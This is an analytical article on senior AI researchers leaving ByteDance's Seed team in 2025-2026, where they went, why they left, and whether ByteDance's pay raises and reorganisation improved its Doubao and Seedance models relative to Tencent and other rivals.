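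Other companies were losing senior people too. Tech星球 counted more than 100 moves in a year among senior AI staff at China's large technology companies and leading model startups, and said the count was incomplete. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, left to start a company. At Tencent, Bo Liefeng and Pang Tianyu were leaving by November. Hu Han, who led Tencent's work on models that interpret images, had resigned in July to start a business, according to 吴怼怼's *AI人事变阵* ("AI staff change formation", 2026).

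Allen, a headhunter, told Tech星球 that departures from ByteDance look worse than they are because it employs so many AI staff. A team of 1,000 that loses 70 people has lost the same share as a team of 100 that loses seven, but the press has ten times as many departures to report. However, Allen also said that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI's Kimi team were more stable, and that very few core members of DeepSeek had left to start companies. If those teams also lose a smaller share of their staff, size explains only part of ByteDance's losses.

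### Where people went

| Destination | Known cases from ByteDance | When |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Nearly 30 Seed staff | By April 2026 |
| Alibaba | A few Seed staff who worked on reinforcement learning and training systems | By November 2026 |
| Meta | Qiao Siyuan from Seed; Song Yang and others from TikTok | By November 2025 |
| Apple | Jiang Lu, who worked on video generation at Seed | 2025 |
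| Startups | Zhou Chang from Seed; Qi Junyuan, who ran Doubao's desktop version; Chen Mian from ByteDance's video editor | Zhou in October 2026; the others by November 2026 |
| Unconfirmed | Gu Quanquan, Huang Wenhao and Cai Tianle | June to November 2026 |

Tencent hired about 30 of the 70, according to KrASIA. Tech星球 had not named the company. The destinations of most of the other 40 are unknown.

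Employees began leaving for Meta before the December raises, and not all of them were AI researchers. Over 800 people left TikTok in the United States between July 2024 and November 2025, and roughly 10% of them joined Meta, according to data in Zhang's article. Song, who had run TikTok's video recommendations, left to run recommendations for Instagram's short videos. Qiao joined ByteDance from Google in early 2025, at about the same time as Seed's head, Wu Yonghui. Qiao left for Meta within months.

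Founders can raise large sums. Qi's company, which makes an AI agent that works across apps, raised several hundred million dollars from investors including HongShan and IDG Capital. According to Tech星球, most former ByteDance employees who start companies choose narrower products over general language models.

Traditional industries are also hiring AI specialists. The best-known example is Wu Tian, a Baidu vice-president who left after almost 20 years and joined Sany, a construction machinery maker. Tech星球 says less senior engineers from the large technology companies are going to carmakers and drug companies.

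None of the four researchers who left Seed between June and November is known to have joined Tencent. Zhou has started a company, Gu reportedly has too, and Huang reportedly may. This fits the investor's view that options can keep people from joining rivals but not from starting a business. Four cases are too few to establish this, and Tencent may have hired others whose names were not reported.

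### Reasons other than pay

Several of these people's jobs had changed. Huang had been a co-founder of the startup 01.AI, where he led the training of a model that topped an international ranking of open-source models. At Seed his main work became testing models rather than building them. In October ByteDance gave safety testing and cooperation with outside evaluators to a new department led by someone else, according to 凤凰网科技's *字节Seed模型评测负责人黄文灏离职，或转身创业* (2026) ("Seed's head of model evaluation, Huang Wenhao, leaves and may start a company").

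Zhou took over Seed's robotics team around June. Within a few months, ByteDance merged some of his research on models that handle images and text into the main language-model group, and he lost responsibility for it. 雷峰网 warns that nobody has shown a direct link between this change and his departure.

字母榜 connects Zhou's exit with Pang's departure from Tencent. In its view, large companies were moving money and chips from image and video generation to agents, whose growth is easier to see. This fits Tencent's merger of its two model departments, but fits ByteDance less well, since ByteDance released a new video model in July.

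Gu complained of slow decisions, which a larger bonus would not have sped up. He said on a LatePost podcast that Seed had spent months discussing and testing some technical proposals before choosing the original one.

People who refuse offers also mention how a team is organised. The ByteDance researcher who turned down a rival's job combining different kinds of image work told 智能涌现 that using visual models in games alone could keep one person busy for five years. Many younger researchers say they want to help train a leading model because the experience will bring them better opportunities later, and some prefer startups for this reason.

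People may also give such reasons because they sound better than money. One researcher turned down more than 2 million yuan a year at Seed for an AI company that offered over 3 million and a higher rank. Startups used to offer less cash than large companies and make up for it with stock options, but Allen says that many now match or exceed large companies' cash pay. A researcher who wants more freedom can therefore join one of these startups without taking a pay cut.

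### Arrivals

ByteDance has also been one of the main beneficiaries of staff moving between companies. Tech星球 names Seed and Tencent's Hunyuan as the two teams that took in the most people, and Allen says that ByteDance, Tencent and Kimi gained more talent than they lost. Guo Daya's move from DeepSeek in April 2026 is the best-known case.

Seed has to hire 70 people a year to replace those who leave and stay at 1,000. The roughly 30 doctoral graduates it planned to recruit through Top Seed in 2026 would fill fewer than half of those places, and a graduate can't immediately replace an engineer who has kept thousands of chips running. Seed would need experienced recruits for the rest, but no count of them has been published, so it is unclear whether the team gained or lost experience over the year.

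Zeng Yan, whose work on Seedance made her an obvious target for recruiters, was still at ByteDance in December. Qin Yujia joined through Top Seed in July 2024 and by August 2026 was leading the final training of Seed's models for office work and agents. Both could probably have earned more elsewhere, but they also got more responsibility, so their staying does not show what pay alone achieved.

### ByteDance's models in 2026

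| Date | Language models | Video models |
|---|---|---|
| February | Doubao 2.0 | Seedance 2.0 |
| June | Doubao 2.1 | |
| July | | Seedance 2.5 |
| August | Doubao 2.2 planned, then postponed | |
| September | Upgrade to Doubao 2.1 Pro | |
| 7 December | Doubao 2.2 still not released | |

ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, set a standard for judging 2026 when he told staff in January that the company's models had to be among the industry's leaders that year, according to the investment site Futunn.

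ByteDance's language models fell short of what the company wanted. When Doubao 2.1 appeared in June, Wallstreetcn said in a headline that it had caught up in programming with Claude Opus 4.7, from the American company Anthropic. Two months later, people close to ByteDance said it had postponed Doubao 2.2 to improve the model's programming, use of software tools and work as an agent. IT之家's *消息称字节跳动豆包大模型2.2将推迟发布，原计划8月推出* (2026) ("Doubao 2.2, planned for August, said to be delayed") reported that ByteDance hoped by the end of the year to make an impact in programming comparable to that of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. By then Zhipu had released GLM-5.3. More than three months after the planned date, 钛媒体 found no sign of Doubao 2.2.

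Zhu Wenjia, who leads the final training of Doubao's chat models, said in a speech on 5 December that ByteDance was not at the front of this wave of AI and that a fairly large gap separated it from the leading laboratories. 财联社's *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！* (2026) ("ByteDance speaks out on large AI models") published the text. Zhu's statement is better evidence than a favourable headline because a company has little reason to understate its own models. Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, expects the company to take until at least 2029 to catch up, according to a headline in ITBear's *张一鸣再谈AI* (2026) ("Zhang Yiming talks about AI again").

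ByteDance did better in video, where its Seedance 2.0 model drew wide attention in February. Version 2.5 can make a 30-second clip in one go and can use up to 30 images, 10 videos and 10 sound recordings as references. But in October, the startup MiniMax challenged ByteDance's lead when its H3 model took first place in the overall ranking of video models by SuperCLUE, a Chinese testing organisation, according to the headline of ITBear's *国产AI视频模型新格局* (2026) ("A new order among Chinese AI video models"). Such rankings depend partly on taste, since people can disagree about which clip looks better.

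Wallstreetcn reported that Doubao models processed more than 180 trillion tokens (small pieces of text, often words or parts of words) a day in June, over ten times as many as a year earlier. The research firm IDC ranked ByteDance's cloud service first in China's market for AI models rented through a public cloud, with a 49.5% share. These figures show that ByteDance is good at getting people to use its models. They are weaker evidence of quality, because customers also care about price, and an agent can use far more tokens than a chatbot for a single request.

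### Tencent's models in 2026

TechNode's *Tencent hires multiple core engineers from ByteDance’s Seed AI team* (2026) reported that Hunyuan 3.0, planned for the second quarter of 2026, was meant to compete with models including GPT-4.5. OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 more than a year earlier, in February 2025.

According to 吴怼怼, Tencent told investors in May that its own token use of a newly released Hunyuan model was about ten times that of the previous one, and that 131 of its products used the new model. This was probably Hunyuan 3.0. If so, Tencent released it on schedule. ByteDance missed its planned date for Doubao 2.2.

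A tenfold rise is encouraging, but Tencent can tell its own departments which model to use, and the old Hunyuan may have had few users. By July, WeChat, Tencent's biggest and most important app, was testing an assistant called Xiaowei that ran mainly on WeLM, a model built by the WeChat team, and passed some difficult questions to DeepSeek. Tencent's best-paid AI team was therefore not yet the app's main supplier. 吴怼怼 explains this partly by cost, since WeChat has a billion users and needs a cheap model that knows its services more than it needs the most capable one.

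### Why the models don't show what pay achieved

New recruits take time to affect a model. Suppose a researcher accepts an offer in January and starts in March. The researcher spends three months learning the company's systems, then helps prepare a training run that lasts from July to October. The company spends two more months on final training and tests, and releases the model in December, almost a year after the offer.

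Doubao 2.0 and Seedance 2.0 therefore came too early to reflect the December raises. According to a LatePost account relayed by 雷峰网, Doubao 2.0's training became unstable in the second half of 2025 as the model grew, and several teams spent about three months changing its design and data. People who were already at Seed solved that problem at their old pay. Doubao 2.2 might have been the first main language model to show much influence from people hired in 2026, but ByteDance has not released it.

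The companies' computing power was growing at the same time as pay, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to any improvement in their models.

Both companies also reorganised. 钛媒体's *字节Seed大重组* ("Seed's great reorganisation") reported that Seed had five new main departments by October. One prepares data for pretraining, one works on reinforcement learning, two do the final training for work and chat, and one handles safety. Before Wu arrived in 2025, some teams met to share progress only once every three months. He made the meetings monthly, with core teams talking roughly every two weeks, and got groups to share data and code. These changes cost much less than the pay rises and may have helped the models as much.

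ByteDance has also chosen a slower way to improve its models. In July, Zhang Yiming ruled out distillation, the common practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers, even if that meant falling behind for a while. Zhu said distilled data would improve a model quickly but hide whether the team's own pretraining was any good, so the team would learn less. He also said distillation would become less useful as models did more of their reasoning in a form that people cannot read. A competitor that uses distillation could therefore release a better model than ByteDance's with less talented and lower-paid staff.

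The leading laboratories also have more data. Zhu cited an industry estimate that they pretrain on nearly 200 trillion tokens, several times as many as Chinese companies use. At least half of those tokens may be text written by other AI models. To get 100 trillion usable tokens of such text, a company might have to generate 1,000 trillion and discard the rest. High pay can attract people who know how to select the usable text, but ByteDance would still need enough chips to generate the full amount.

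There is no unaffected company to compare ByteDance with. Allen told Tech星球 that after the offers of triple pay in late 2025, one startup raised pay for many of its core staff to about 10 million yuan a year to keep them. When rivals match each other's raises, departures may not fall, even though ByteDance might have lost many more people without its own.

### Is the money well spent?

The case for higher pay is that it costs little compared with other spending. On the invented payroll of 3.2 billion yuan a year for Seed's 1,000 people, a 10% raise for everyone would cost 320 million yuan (about $47 million). If the raise halved departures from 70 to 35, ByteDance would pay about 9.1 million yuan for each person it kept. That figure is high because most of the money would go to people who would have stayed anyway. The raise would still cover its cost if those 35 people together prevented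 seven failed training runs a year, at 50 million yuan each.

In August, ByteDance was also discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters, according to DoNews' list. This larger, riskier project makes experienced staff more valuable. Zhu also said that Seed's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had fallen fairly quickly in 2026. If so, the team may have made progress that users have not yet seen.

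ByteDance raised pay and issued Doubao shares, but the leaders of its model evaluation and much of its visual research still left within a few weeks of each other. Higher pay could not solve Huang's lack of a model to build or the slow decisions that frustrated Gu. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the two developers that Allen considers most stable, are much smaller than ByteDance and offer researchers a more central role in the work.

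A general raise is also a poorly targeted way to stop Tencent from hiring ByteDance's staff. Doubling the pay of the 30 people who left for Tencent, at 2.5 million yuan each, would have cost 75 million yuan a year, less than a quarter of the cost of the 10% raise. ByteDance could not know in advance whom Tencent would approach, but doubling the pay of 100 likely targets would have cost 250 million yuan, still less than the general raise. This would have given those 100 people a much stronger reason to stay, but it would also have given the other 900 a new reason to leave.
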